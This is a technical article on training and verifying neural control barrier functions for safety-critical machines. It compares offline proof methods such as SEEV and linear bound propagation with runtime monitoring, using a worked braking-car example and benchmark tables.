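# Proving learned control barriers offline versus detecting their violations at runtime

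## What a learned barrier promises and how it can be wrong

A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a machine and marks the region where that number is zero or more as safe. If the function satisfies certain inequalities, a machine that starts in that region can stay there forever. Control engineers use these functions to keep a car at a safe following distance, for example, or to stop a satellite from drifting into its neighbour. They used to construct the functions by hand, but in recent years many researchers have trained neural networks instead, because a network can represent far more complicated regions than a person can write down.

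A network trained in this way, called a *learned barrier*, may violate the inequalities at some states. There are two main ways to deal with this. *Offline verification* tries to prove, before deployment, that the inequalities hold at every state in a region. A *runtime monitor* is software that watches the running system and raises an alarm when it finds evidence of a failure.

### The three barrier conditions

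The *state* x of a machine lists the quantities that determine how it will move next, such as position and speed. The *control input* u is whatever the controller can set, such as braking force, usually within limits. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network itself, that chooses u in each state. The *dynamics* describe how the state changes:

x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x' is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the part of the motion that happens whatever the controller does, and g(x) converts the input into motion. The problem also includes a set of initial states, where the machine may start, and a set of unsafe states, such as collisions.

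Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three *barrier conditions* for a function B:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B' + α(B) ≥ 0 at every state where B(x) ≥ 0.

B' is the rate at which B changes as the machine moves, which equals the gradient of B multiplied by f(x) + g(x)u. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice, α(B) = B, gives the rate condition B' + B ≥ 0, which *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses. Under this condition, B may fall by at most 10 per second where B is 10, by at most 1 per second where B is 1, and not at all where B is 0.

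The safety proof starts with the machine in a state where B has a positive value B₀. While the rate condition holds, the product of B and eᵗ cannot decrease, because its derivative, eᵗ(B' + B), is never negative. After t seconds, B is therefore at least B₀e⁻ᵗ, which shrinks towards zero but stays positive. Every unsafe state has a negative B, so the machine cannot reach one while the rate condition holds.

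The proof needs an extra condition when the system starts at exactly B = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) requires that the gradient of B not vanish on the boundary, and then applies a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) instead extends the rate condition to states where B is slightly negative, so that the exponential bound covers this case too.

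Some earlier, stricter definitions did not let B fall anywhere. Ames and colleagues consider that too conservative, because the machine can then never go below the highest value of B it has reached. For example, a car 300 metres from a wall could not use up any of its margin.

The rate condition comes in two versions. In the first, u is the input chosen by a given policy, and a valid B proves that this policy is safe. The second only requires that some permitted input satisfy the inequality. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a supremum over all inputs within the machine's limits. A B that meets this second condition shows that a safe way of driving exists, but a particular policy may still be unsafe. Engineers therefore often add a filter that replaces the policy's input at each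 moment with the nearest one that satisfies the inequality.

### Training on sampled states

The conditions apply to infinitely many states, and training can only visit finitely many. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, describe the usual compromise: sample a large number of states at random, and penalise the network at each one by the amount by which it breaks a condition. In the version that Yu and colleagues set out, the loss is the sum of three averages:

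- max(−B, 0) over sampled initial states
- max(B, 0) over sampled unsafe states
- max(−B' − B, 0) over sampled states where B ≥ 0

Gradient descent adjusts the weights of B, and often the policy's weights too, to shrink this sum. When the formula for the dynamics is unknown, the training program estimates B' by running the system briefly from the sampled state.

When the loss reaches zero, no sampled state violates a condition by an amount the loss can measure. The second average is also zero if B is exactly 0 at an unsafe state, which condition 2 forbids, so *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a small margin to that term. The states between the samples remain unchecked. Dawson and colleagues call a zero loss statistical evidence and warn that it does not guarantee a valid barrier. In one of their examples, they trained a barrier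 for a satellite with a six-dimensional state on 100,000 sampled states. A regular grid with that many points would have fewer than seven values along each dimension, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units can vary considerably between them. Vertovec and colleagues therefore treat a trained network as a candidate barrier until someone has verified it.

Unlike ordinary training on samples, some training methods close the gaps themselves. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, compute the loss over whole sets of states, using bounds that enclose every value the network can take on each set, so a loss of zero proves the barrier valid. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use the structure of monotone systems, in which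 raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. If everything above an unsafe state is also unsafe, a finite number of checks covers the continuous space. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables this way.

### A car approaching a wall

A small example shows how a barrier can go wrong. A car is d metres from a wall and approaches it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by any amount a from 0 to 5 m/s², so d' = −v and v' = −a. The unsafe states are those in which the car has reached the wall and is still moving. Suppose that training has produced the barrier

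B = d − v²/12

A real network would have thousands of weights, but this formula can be checked by hand. A car travelling at v m/s that brakes at a constant a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so B is the distance that would be left over if the brakes gave 6 m/s², but they give only 5 m/s².

The first two conditions hold. If the car always starts at least 100 metres away and at no more than 20 m/s, B is at least 66.67 at the start, and at the wall B is negative for any speed above zero. The rate condition is where the trouble lies. The formula gives B' = −v + va/6, which is largest under full braking, when it equals −v/6. At d = 35 and v = 20:

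- B = 35 − 400/12 = 1.67
- B' = −20/6 = −3.33
- B' + B = −1.67

B is positive, so the state lies in the *claimed safe region*, the set of states that the learned barrier labels safe. But satisfying the inequality there would take braking of 5.5 m/s², more than any permitted input provides, so both versions of the condition fail.

At 50 metres and the same speed, the two versions give different results. B is 16.67. A policy that coasts makes B' equal to −20, so the sum is −3.33 and the condition fails for that policy. Full braking would bring the sum to 13.33, so a suitable input exists, and a filter would need to apply only 1 m/s² of braking to satisfy the inequality.

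A *condition violation* is a state at which one of the barrier conditions is false. A *safety violation* occurs when the system enters an unsafe state. At 35 metres the car has not touched anything, so there has been no safety violation. But it needs 40 metres to stop, and even under full braking it hits the wall about 2.6 seconds later at 7 m/s. In this case the condition violation precedes the safety violation. Other states show that the two do not always occur together. In each row below, the car brakes fully from the given state onwards.

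| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | B | B' + B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 16.67 | 13.33 | Stops 10 m short |
| 38 | 20 | 4.67 | 1.33 | Hits the wall at 4.5 m/s |
| 35 | 20 | 1.67 | −1.67 | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
| 3.8 | 6 | 0.80 | −0.20 | Stops 0.2 m short |

The condition fails at 3.8 metres and 6 m/s, although the car does not crash. At 38 metres and 20 m/s the condition holds, but the car still crashes. This crash is consistent with the safety proof, which requires the condition to hold at every state along the way, because the braking car later passes through states where the condition fails. One successful check at the current state is therefore weak evidence of safety by itself.

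Part of this depends on the choice of α. With α(B) = 2B, the sum at 35 metres and 20 m/s is exactly zero, so the condition is no longer violated there, but the car still crashes. No choice of α fixes the flaw in the barrier, because on the boundary, where B = 0, α(B) is zero by definition and B' is still −v/6, which is negative for any moving car. The car can therefore always leave the claimed safe region at that edge.

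Such a barrier might have come from too few samples. For distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, states that violate the rate condition even under full braking make up about 1.9% of the claimed safe region. A set of 100 random samples from that region would miss all of them about 15% of the time, while a few thousand samples would almost certainly hit some. Sampling therefore works fairly well with only two state variables, but it gets much harder with six or twelve, where the violating states can occupy a far smaller share of the space.

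Alternatively, the simulator may have been wrong. If its brakes gave 6 m/s², full braking would make B' exactly zero, and the rate condition would hold at every state with B ≥ 0. Neither more samples nor a complete proof about the simulated car would reveal a problem. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists both incomplete data and this mismatch between simulation and reality as reasons a learned barrier may fail once deployed. More computing time can help with incomplete data but not with a wrong simulator.

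Condition violations can be common in trained networks. Yu and colleagues tested a learned policy and barrier for a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone stayed out of the unsafe set 93.99% of the time, but the rate condition held only 45.38% of the time. They estimated B' from states observed 0.1 seconds apart, so they may have miscounted some borderline cases. In a second test, with a ship on a river, the policy was safe close to 100% of the time, but its barrier did markedly worse.

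The two kinds of violation are measured differently. In *VertexCBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) measure safety violations after training by running the system forward from sampled states. They report a false-safe rate, which is the share of the claimed safe region from which the system ends up leaving the allowed set. For the braking car, over the same range of distances and speeds and with full braking throughout, the false-safe rate is 2.5%. The 1.9% of states that violate the rate condition overlap with these, but neither group contains the other. Cao and colleagues make the same distinction. Their monitor collects evidence against the barrier condition, and they caution against reading its alarm as a direct prediction that the system will enter an unsafe state.

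### Every state, or only the path

Someone who wants to rely on a learned barrier can verify it offline or monitor it at runtime. Offline verification aims to show that the barrier's conditions hold at all states in the region of interest, while a runtime monitor checks them along the path the system actually takes.

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the difference in size with a grid. Suppose that a reliable check needs ten points per unit of length. Covering a cube with sides of length one then takes 10^n points in n dimensions, or a million in six, while a path about as long as one side needs ten. They conclude that most of the work in checking the whole space is wasted, since any single run visits a negligible part of it. They acknowledge that the path may not be known in advance. A monitor has to check while the machine is moving, and can look ahead only as far as it can predict.

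The two tasks can also correctly give different answers about the same barrier. Suppose the car starts 100 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and immediately brakes fully. It stops with 60 metres to spare and never comes near a state where the rate condition fails, so a monitor that checks only the states the car passes through should raise no alarm. An offline verifier with the right braking figure should still reject the barrier because of states such as the one at 35 metres. If the driver brakes later on another day, the car may reach that state, and an alarm would then be too late to prevent the crash.

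## How to attempt a proof before deployment

An offline verifier needs a complete mathematical description: the dynamics, the input limits, the function α, the barrier network's weights and activation functions, and the region to cover, with the initial and unsafe states marked. A proof about one particular policy also needs that policy's weights. The user also sets a time limit, after which the program stops without an answer.

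Vertovec and colleagues combine conditions 2 and 3 into one formula. It requires that at every allowed state, either B is negative or the largest possible B' plus αB is at least zero, and that at every unsafe state B is negative. The verifier can therefore discard any state where B is negative, outside the claimed safe region, without considering how the machine moves there, which saves a lot of work. The condition on initial states is a separate, easier check because it involves neither the gradient nor the dynamics.

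Finding the largest possible B' takes no search. B' is linear in u, so when each input has its own range, the best value lies at one end of that range. For the car with the barrier B = d − v²/12, this is full braking, and the sum B' + B becomes

S = d − v²/12 − v/6

The verifier must either show that S ≥ 0 at every state with d ≥ v²/12, or find a state where this fails.

### Searching for a violation with a solver

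The most general method uses a program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to search for a state that makes the formula false. Most papers on learned barriers use dReal, a solver that accepts formulas with exponentials, sines and other nonlinear functions of real numbers.

dReal works on boxes of states. It computes the range that each expression could take over a box, and discards the box if those ranges rule out a violation. Otherwise it shrinks the box or splits it and tries again. Four boxes from the car example show the possible outcomes:

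- *80 to 100 metres, 0 to 10 m/s.* S is at least 80 − 8.33 − 1.67 = 70, so the solver discards the box.
- *0 to 10 metres, 15 to 20 m/s.* B is at most 10 − 18.75 = −8.75. The whole box lies outside the claimed safe region, and the solver discards it too.
- *30 to 40 metres, 15 to 20 m/s.* B could be anywhere from −3.33 to 21.25 and S anywhere from −6.67 to 18.75. The solver has to split this box.
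- *34.5 to 35 metres, 19.8 to 20 m/s.* B is at least 1.17 and S is at most −0.97, so every state in the box is a counterexample.

The solver can stop at the first counterexample. If the barrier is valid, there is none, and the solver has to discard every box before it has a proof. dReal works to a small numerical tolerance, so a state it returns may only come close to violating the condition. The user should evaluate the formula at that state to check whether the violation is real.

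Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for neural networks because it ignores how terms depend on each other. If d lies between 0 and 10, it puts d − d between −10 and 10, although the answer is always zero. Every unit in a network's second layer recombines the same few inputs, so the ranges widen quickly and the solver needs much smaller boxes. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also attribute the slowness of such solvers to their limited use of graphics processors.

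### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

The structure of ReLU networks allows a more direct proof. Each ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with output zero, or on, with output z. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. The state space therefore divides into flat-sided pieces, one for each pattern that can occur, and B has a constant gradient inside each piece.

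*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, October 2024) uses this structure to verify ReLU barriers exactly. It checks only the pieces that the boundary B = 0 passes through. A machine cannot leave the claimed safe region without crossing that boundary, so it is enough to show that at every boundary state some permitted input keeps B from falling.

A barrier with a single ReLU unit is small enough to verify by hand. For the same car, take

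B = d − 2v − 2 max(0, v − 10)

The unit is off below 10 m/s, where B = d − 2v, and on above 10 m/s, where B = d − 4v + 20. SEEV's algorithm would proceed as follows.

1. *Find one boundary piece.* The algorithm takes a safe sample and an unsafe one, say 100 metres and 0 metres, both at 20 m/s. B is 40 at the first and −60 at the second, so it must be zero somewhere on the line between them. At the midpoint, 50 metres, the unit is on. A *linear program*, which is an optimisation problem with only linear formulas, then determines whether B reaches zero anywhere in that piece. It does, for instance at 60 metres and 20 m/s. Had it not, the algorithm would have halved the line and tried the next midpoint.

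2. *Find the neighbours.* From each known piece, the algorithm flips one unit at a time and solves another linear program to see whether the boundary continues across the border between the two pieces. Here there is one unit to flip. The boundary crosses at 20 metres and 10 m/s, so the piece with the unit off joins the list. The search spreads in this way until it finds no new pieces.

3. *Check each piece.* The algorithm first confirms that no boundary state is unsafe, and then looks for the state where the best input does least well. Below 10 m/s, full braking gives B' = 10 − v, and above 10 m/s it gives B' = 20 − v. Neither is negative at the speeds in its piece.

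4. *Check where pieces meet.* The gradient jumps at these places, which the paper calls hinges. There must be an input that moves the machine into one of the adjoining pieces without lowering B there. At 20 metres and 10 m/s, full braking takes the car into the slower piece, where B' is exactly zero at that point.

This barrier is valid at speeds up to 20 m/s, but it is conservative. At 20 m/s, it labels states safe only at distances of 60 metres or more, although the car can stop in 40.

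In a real network, checking each piece in step 3 means solving an optimisation problem over the states in that piece. If each input has a symmetric range, the maximum over inputs becomes a sum of absolute values, which removes one layer of the search. If the dynamics are also linear, the problem reduces to a linear program. Zhang and colleagues try quick tests like these first and use dReal or another exact method only for what remains. For example, if B is already rising under zero input at a hinge, nothing more needs checking there.

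SEEV's search follows one connected stretch of boundary, so the user has to repeat it for every separate part of the initial and unsafe sets. The proof also does not cover the rate condition in the interior. A barrier that passes SEEV can keep the machine safe and still violate B' + B ≥ 0 at some state well inside the region, because a different α is needed there.

The table gives a selection of the timings, which come from a workstation with an Intel i7-11700KF processor and an Nvidia RTX 3080 graphics card. The "earlier exact method" also enumerates pieces, but solves a nonlinear optimisation problem on each one.

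| Benchmark | State variables | Network (layers × units) | Boundary pieces | SEEV | Earlier exact method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a polynomial system | 2 | 2 × 256 | 15 | 2.5 s | 315 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s | over 3 h |
| Obstacle avoidance, an aircraft near a tree trunk | 3 | 4 × 16 | 136 | 0.65 s | 36.7 s | over 3 h |
| Obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s | over 3 h |
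| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 2 × 8 | 2,200 | 9.8 s | 179 s | not applicable |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s | not applicable |
| hi-ord₈, an eighth-order system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h | over 3 h |

dReal did not time out on the spacecraft. It needs an explicit formula for the system with its controller, and the spacecraft's controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, so Zhang and colleagues could not apply it directly.

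The results in six and eight dimensions are less remarkable than they look because both systems have linear dynamics, the easiest case for step 3, and very small networks, with at most 16 units per layer. The largest networks in the table, with 512 units per layer, belong to a system with only two state variables.

### Bounding the network with straight lines

Many learned barriers use smooth activation functions such as tanh, which have no linear pieces to enumerate. *Linear bound propagation* handles these by replacing each curve with two straight lines that bound it from below and above.

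Li and colleagues use a small function, ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, to illustrate how a network breaks down into simple steps. If x lies between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input, z = 2x − 1, lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(z) is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2, which equals x, so the function lies between 3 and x + 3. At x = 0.5, the upper bound is too high by 0.5. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0.5, the bounds become exact, because ReLU(z) equals 0 throughout the lower half and z throughout the upper half.

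For a full network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has two linear functions of the state, one never above B and one never below it. The bounds are still written in terms of the original inputs, so d − d cancels to zero. A pass takes about as much computation as one gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

The car's barrier, whose only curved term is v²/12, shows how accurate these lines are. Over a range of speeds of width w, the straight line joining the two ends of the curve is too high by at most w²/48. Halving the range cuts this error to a quarter, from 8.33 metres over the full range of 0 to 20 m/s to 2.08 metres over half of it. If the margin at some state is 0.1 metres, a range about 2.2 m/s wide is narrow enough to confirm it. A margin of a millimetre needs a range of about 0.2 m/s.

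The rate condition is harder than B itself because it contains the gradient of the network. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix for each layer, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear. Vertovec and colleagues bound such products with a trick from the 1970s, the McCormick relaxation. If p is never below p₀ and q never below q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives

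pq ≥ q₀p + p₀q − p₀q₀

and the right-hand side is linear in p and q. They apply the relaxation once for each pair of layers, and then again to multiply the gradient by the dynamics. For f and g they use a straight-line approximation around the middle of the region, plus a bound on the error it leaves.

They divide the state space into *simplices*, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function takes its highest and lowest values over a simplex at the corners, and there are only n + 1 of those in n dimensions, against 2ⁿ for a box. For each simplex of allowed states, the verifier does the following:

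1. It computes linear bounds on B. If the upper bound is negative at every corner, the simplex lies outside the claimed safe region and passes.
2. It computes a linear lower bound on the sum B' + αB. If this is at least zero at every corner, the simplex passes.
3. It swaps the upper and lower bounds to look for a state where B is certainly not negative and the sum certainly is. Such a state is a counterexample, and the verifier stops.
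4. If none of these tests settles the matter, it cuts the simplex in two along its longest edge and starts again on both halves.

Simplices of unsafe states need only the first test. This alternation of bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*. Earlier versions for barriers, including the one in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), worked on networks with ReLU units.

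Vertovec and colleagues published their results in November 2025. They used hardware that was modest for the time, an Intel i7-6700K processor with 16 GB of memory and an Nvidia GTX 1060. Every network had tanh units, and they gave dReal identically trained networks.

| Benchmark | State variables | Units per layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2, with exponential and sine terms | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
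| Barrier 3, with an L-shaped obstacle | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4, an aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.37 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.68 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | no result |
| Cart-Pole, a cart balancing a pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.84 s | no result |

The method proved all six barriers valid over the whole state space. Bound propagation was more than 300 times as fast as dReal on the benchmarks where dReal finished. The paper reports no dReal results for 2D-Control and Cart-Pole, the two benchmarks with a control input.

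Both tables include Darboux, which took SEEV 2.5 seconds and bound propagation 144.68 seconds, but these times do not show that SEEV is faster. The networks differ in size and activation function, SEEV ran on a graphics card two generations newer, and SEEV checks only the boundary while bound propagation covers the whole region. Vertovec and colleagues decline to compare their times with those of ReLU verifiers.

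The general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, applies the same ideas to almost any formula that a neural-network library can express. It starts with the steps that need the least computation. First it picks many random candidate states and moves each one step by step towards a violation, which often exposes a bad barrier quickly. If that fails, it computes bounds once over the whole region. If the bounds don't settle the question, it splits the region and continues searching for counterexamples inside the smaller ones. It usually cuts along the direction where the slope of the bound multiplied by the width of the region is largest, since a cut there is likely to help most. If time runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

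### What drives the cost

The number of states to cover grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in the grid example of Henzinger and colleagues. With 100 points along each axis, a grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions, 100 million in four and 10¹² in six. A computer that checks a million points per second would take a hundredth of a second, under two minutes and about twelve days, respectively. Checking every point would still not be a proof without a bound on how much the barrier can change between neighbouring points.

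Adaptive splitting does much better than a uniform grid because large regions with a comfortable margin pass without being split. In the Darboux example, Vertovec and colleagues found that most splits occurred where B or the sum in the rate condition was close to zero. The number of regions still grows exponentially with dimension. The four benchmarks with two layers of 64 units needed as many regions as a uniform grid with 29 to 60 cells per axis. Cart-Pole needed the equivalent of about 42 per axis, or about three million regions in four dimensions. The same resolution in six dimensions would give more than five billion, which would take about six weeks at the Cart-Pole run's rate of roughly 1,400 regions per second. This is only an extrapolation, and a newer graphics card would shorten the time considerably, but it explains why a network of ordinary size can be verifiable in three dimensions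 and impractical to verify in six.

Larger networks take longer to check per region. Bound propagation processed about 1,000 regions per second on Barrier 4 but only 63 per second on Darboux, whose network has about 15 times as many weights. So the Darboux run took nearly six times as long, even though it had one fewer state variable and about a third as many regions.

Checking only the boundary removes one dimension. On the grid with 100 points per axis, a boundary in six dimensions passes through roughly 10¹⁰ cells, which takes hours instead of days to check at a million cells per second. SEEV reduces the work further because its pieces can be any size. A network with two layers of 256 units split the Darboux boundary into 15 pieces, while one with a single layer of 128 units split an obstacle-avoidance boundary into 5,778. SEEV's running time therefore depends heavily on the number of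 boundary pieces and how hard each one is to check, not only on the dimension and the number of weights.

The algorithm also has to search for each piece's neighbours. The 4-layer spacecraft network has 32 units, so the algorithm may have to solve up to 32 linear programs per piece, or about 157,000 for all 4,918 pieces. Checking hinges can take even more computation, since the algorithm may have to consider combinations of several pieces. In practice, the quick tests were enough for most hinges, and checking hinges took 14.3 of the 60.1 seconds.

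### Training a barrier that is easier to verify

Training can reduce the number of pieces, since it depends on the network's weights. Extra pieces can bring the barrier closer to the true safety limit, but a trained network often has many that don't. The hand-made ReLU barrier for the car has two pieces and classifies distances of 60 metres or more as safe at 20 m/s. With four equally wide pieces, that threshold could fall to 50 metres, and with ten, to 44, which is close to the true limit of 40.

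Zhang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalises boundary pieces. During training, they cluster the samples where B is close to zero, compare which units are on for each pair of samples within a cluster, and penalise the differences. Gradient descent cannot use a unit's abrupt switch between off and on, so they replace the switch with a smooth curve when computing the penalty. Increasing the penalty's weight makes training favour a simple boundary more strongly. The table shows the number of boundary pieces for three spacecraft networks.

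| Spacecraft network | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 |
| 2 layers of 16 units | verification timed out | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 |

For the 4-layer network, the strongest penalty removed about 90% of the pieces, and the barrier still covered the same share of the safe states, 98.64%. The paper does not give a verification time for the version with 627 pieces, but if each piece took as long as in the 60.1-second run, verification would take about 8 seconds. The results were more mixed on the obstacle-avoidance problem. In one network, the number of pieces fell from 40 to 13, but the barrier covered about 6% less of the safe states.

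As the third row shows, increasing the width from 8 to 16 units per layer multiplied the number of pieces by more than 30, even under the strongest penalty.

Verification can also improve the barrier. When SEEV finds a counterexample, it adds that state to the training samples and training resumes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Darboux and hi-ord₈ with four network shapes each and three random starts per shape, for at most 50 passes through the data. Adding counterexamples raised the number of runs that produced a barrier that passed verification from 1 to 12 out of 24. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues similarly place branch and bound inside the training loop in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*.

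Half of the runs still failed, on networks with at most 16 units per layer. This kind of loop also runs the verifier many times, so a proof that takes half an hour is a much bigger obstacle during training than in a single final check.

### Faster and larger proofs in 2026

*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents LightCROWN, a method for networks with tanh units that tightens the bounds so that fewer regions need splitting. The slope of tanh is greatest at zero and falls steadily on both sides. If a unit's input lies between 0.5 and 1.5, its slope therefore lies between the values at those two points, 0.79 and 0.18. LightCROWN uses these exact limits, whereas earlier tools drew straight lines around the slope as well. On an inverted pendulum, a simple car model and a planar quadrotor, it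 verified up to 100% of the barriers in a test and was faster than the earlier branch-and-bound method.

LightCROWN also checks only the boundary. It lays a grid over the state space and keeps the cells where B is positive at some corners and negative at others. This misses a cell when a curved boundary enters and leaves through the same side, because all the corners then have the same sign. LightCROWN rules this out by assuming that B is close to monotone inside each cell, so its proofs depend on a grid fine enough to make that true.

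The work on monotone systems brought a much larger jump in size in November 2026. Alavi and colleagues trained and certified the barrier for their network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds, using 13,666 queries to a simulator. A traffic network with 1,000 state variables took 542 seconds. They also compared their method, on a model of interacting species, with one that trains a barrier using counterexamples from a solver. The solver-based method succeeded in 47.5 seconds with two species but failed to converge within 12 hours with three or more. Their own method needed about 10 seconds for a hundred species.

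These proofs avoid the exponential growth because, in a monotone system, simulating only the highest and lowest corners of a box bounds where every state in it can go in one step. If adding state variables does not increase the number of boxes, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Proof time also depends on factors other than size, since a 1,000-variable model of ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA took almost four hours.

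The car belongs to this class if its position coordinate increases towards the wall. If one car is further along and faster than another and brakes no harder, it will still be further along and at least as fast a moment later. The car's unsafe set also has the right shape, because any state further along and faster than a collision is also a collision. An aircraft that has to fly around a tree does not qualify, because a position further along may be safely past the trunk. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the unsafe set would still need the right shape. So for the spacecraft and the aircraft, the practical choices are still to enumerate the pieces or use branch and bound.

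## What a proof, a counterexample or a timeout shows

With any of these methods, a run ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and each outcome supports a different claim about the barrier.

### What a proof covers

A proof of all three barrier conditions covers every state in the region. If the policy always applies an input that satisfies the rate condition, a machine that starts in the claimed safe region stays there for as long as it runs. Testing cannot establish this. But the proof applies only to a machine that exactly obeys the equations and limits the engineer gave the verifier.

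The car's barrier B = d − v²/12 is valid if the brakes give 6 m/s², so a verifier given that figure correctly proves the barrier valid. On a wet road where the brakes give only 5 m/s², the barrier still classifies 33.4 metres as safe at 20 m/s, but a car that brakes fully from there hits the wall at about 8 m/s. The verifier's output contains no warning of this because its calculation didn't include road conditions.

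The engineer can instead widen the model, so that the verifier must prove the rate condition for every braking limit from 4.5 to 6 m/s². The old barrier fails, but d − v²/9 passes because full braking at 4.5 m/s² keeps it constant and stronger braking makes it rise. The tradeoff is that a car travelling at 20 m/s now needs 44.4 metres to count as safe. The new proof covers the wet road, but not an icy one where the brakes give only 2 m/s².

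Sensing and timing matter in the same way. If the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², the barrier d − v²/10 is valid, and a car 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s must brake fully at once. If the controller takes a tenth of a second to respond, braking starts at 38 metres and the car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. A sensor that overestimates the distance by two metres has the same effect. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes a controller that updates infinitely often, which no processor can do, and they call this gap an open question.

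A proof can rest on many assumptions, as a medical example shows. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neural network choosing doses of the antibiotic vancomycin never pushes the concentration in a patient's blood above a toxic limit, however many doses it gives. A network verifier checks that, from any concentration below the limit, the next dose cannot raise it above the limit. Rocq, a program that checks written mathematical proofs, confirms that a network with this property keeps the concentration below the limit forever.

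The proof treats the body as one well-mixed volume, although more accurate models exist. It also assumes that the network receives the true concentration, that doses come at regular intervals, and that the patient absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and failing kidneys would clear the drug more slowly than the model assumes. The proof covers only the stated property, which a controller could satisfy by never giving any drug and leaving the infection untreated.

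### Rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every step. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can make a verifier's result wrong. Their systematic search found inputs that contradict a verifier's results for a trained network.

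Even the order of additions can change a floating-point result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in double precision equals 0 when computed from left to right and 1 when the subtraction is done first. They built networks with hidden behaviour that only particular hardware or software settings trigger, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

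Those networks were deliberately built to cause errors, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary ones. A certificate here is a claim that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the network's classification. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, and none at the usual test sizes of 0.141 to 0.3. When Murray modified the networks by adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic, up to 7.9% of the certificates were false.

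These networks were classifiers, and a barrier's rate condition also involves a gradient, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But for a barrier that engineers trained themselves, rounding is probably a much smaller worry than a wrong model. Single-precision numbers near 35 are about four millionths apart, so storing the car's distance introduces an error of a few micrometres, while the wrong braking figure shifts the safe distance at 20 m/s by 6.7 metres. Engineers can easily leave room for rounding by having the verifier prove that the sum is at least some small positive number.

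### What a counterexample refutes

A counterexample is a state where the barrier breaks one of its conditions, so the barrier cannot prove safety in its present form. The machine may never reach that state, and reaching it may not lead to harm. The car at 3.8 metres and 6 m/s, for example, still stops in time.

How serious a counterexample is depends on which condition fails. Zhang and colleagues separate unsafe states that the barrier labels safe from boundary states where no permitted input keeps B from falling. The first is a labelling error. The second means that the machine can leave the claimed safe region there, whatever α is. A failure in the interior may only mean that α is a poor choice. For example, at 3.8 metres and 6 m/s, replacing α(B) = B with 2B raises the sum from −0.20 to 0.60.

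The engineer can then simulate the machine from the counterexample. If the machine reaches an unsafe state even under the best possible inputs, as the car does when it brakes fully from 35 metres, the safe label is wrong.

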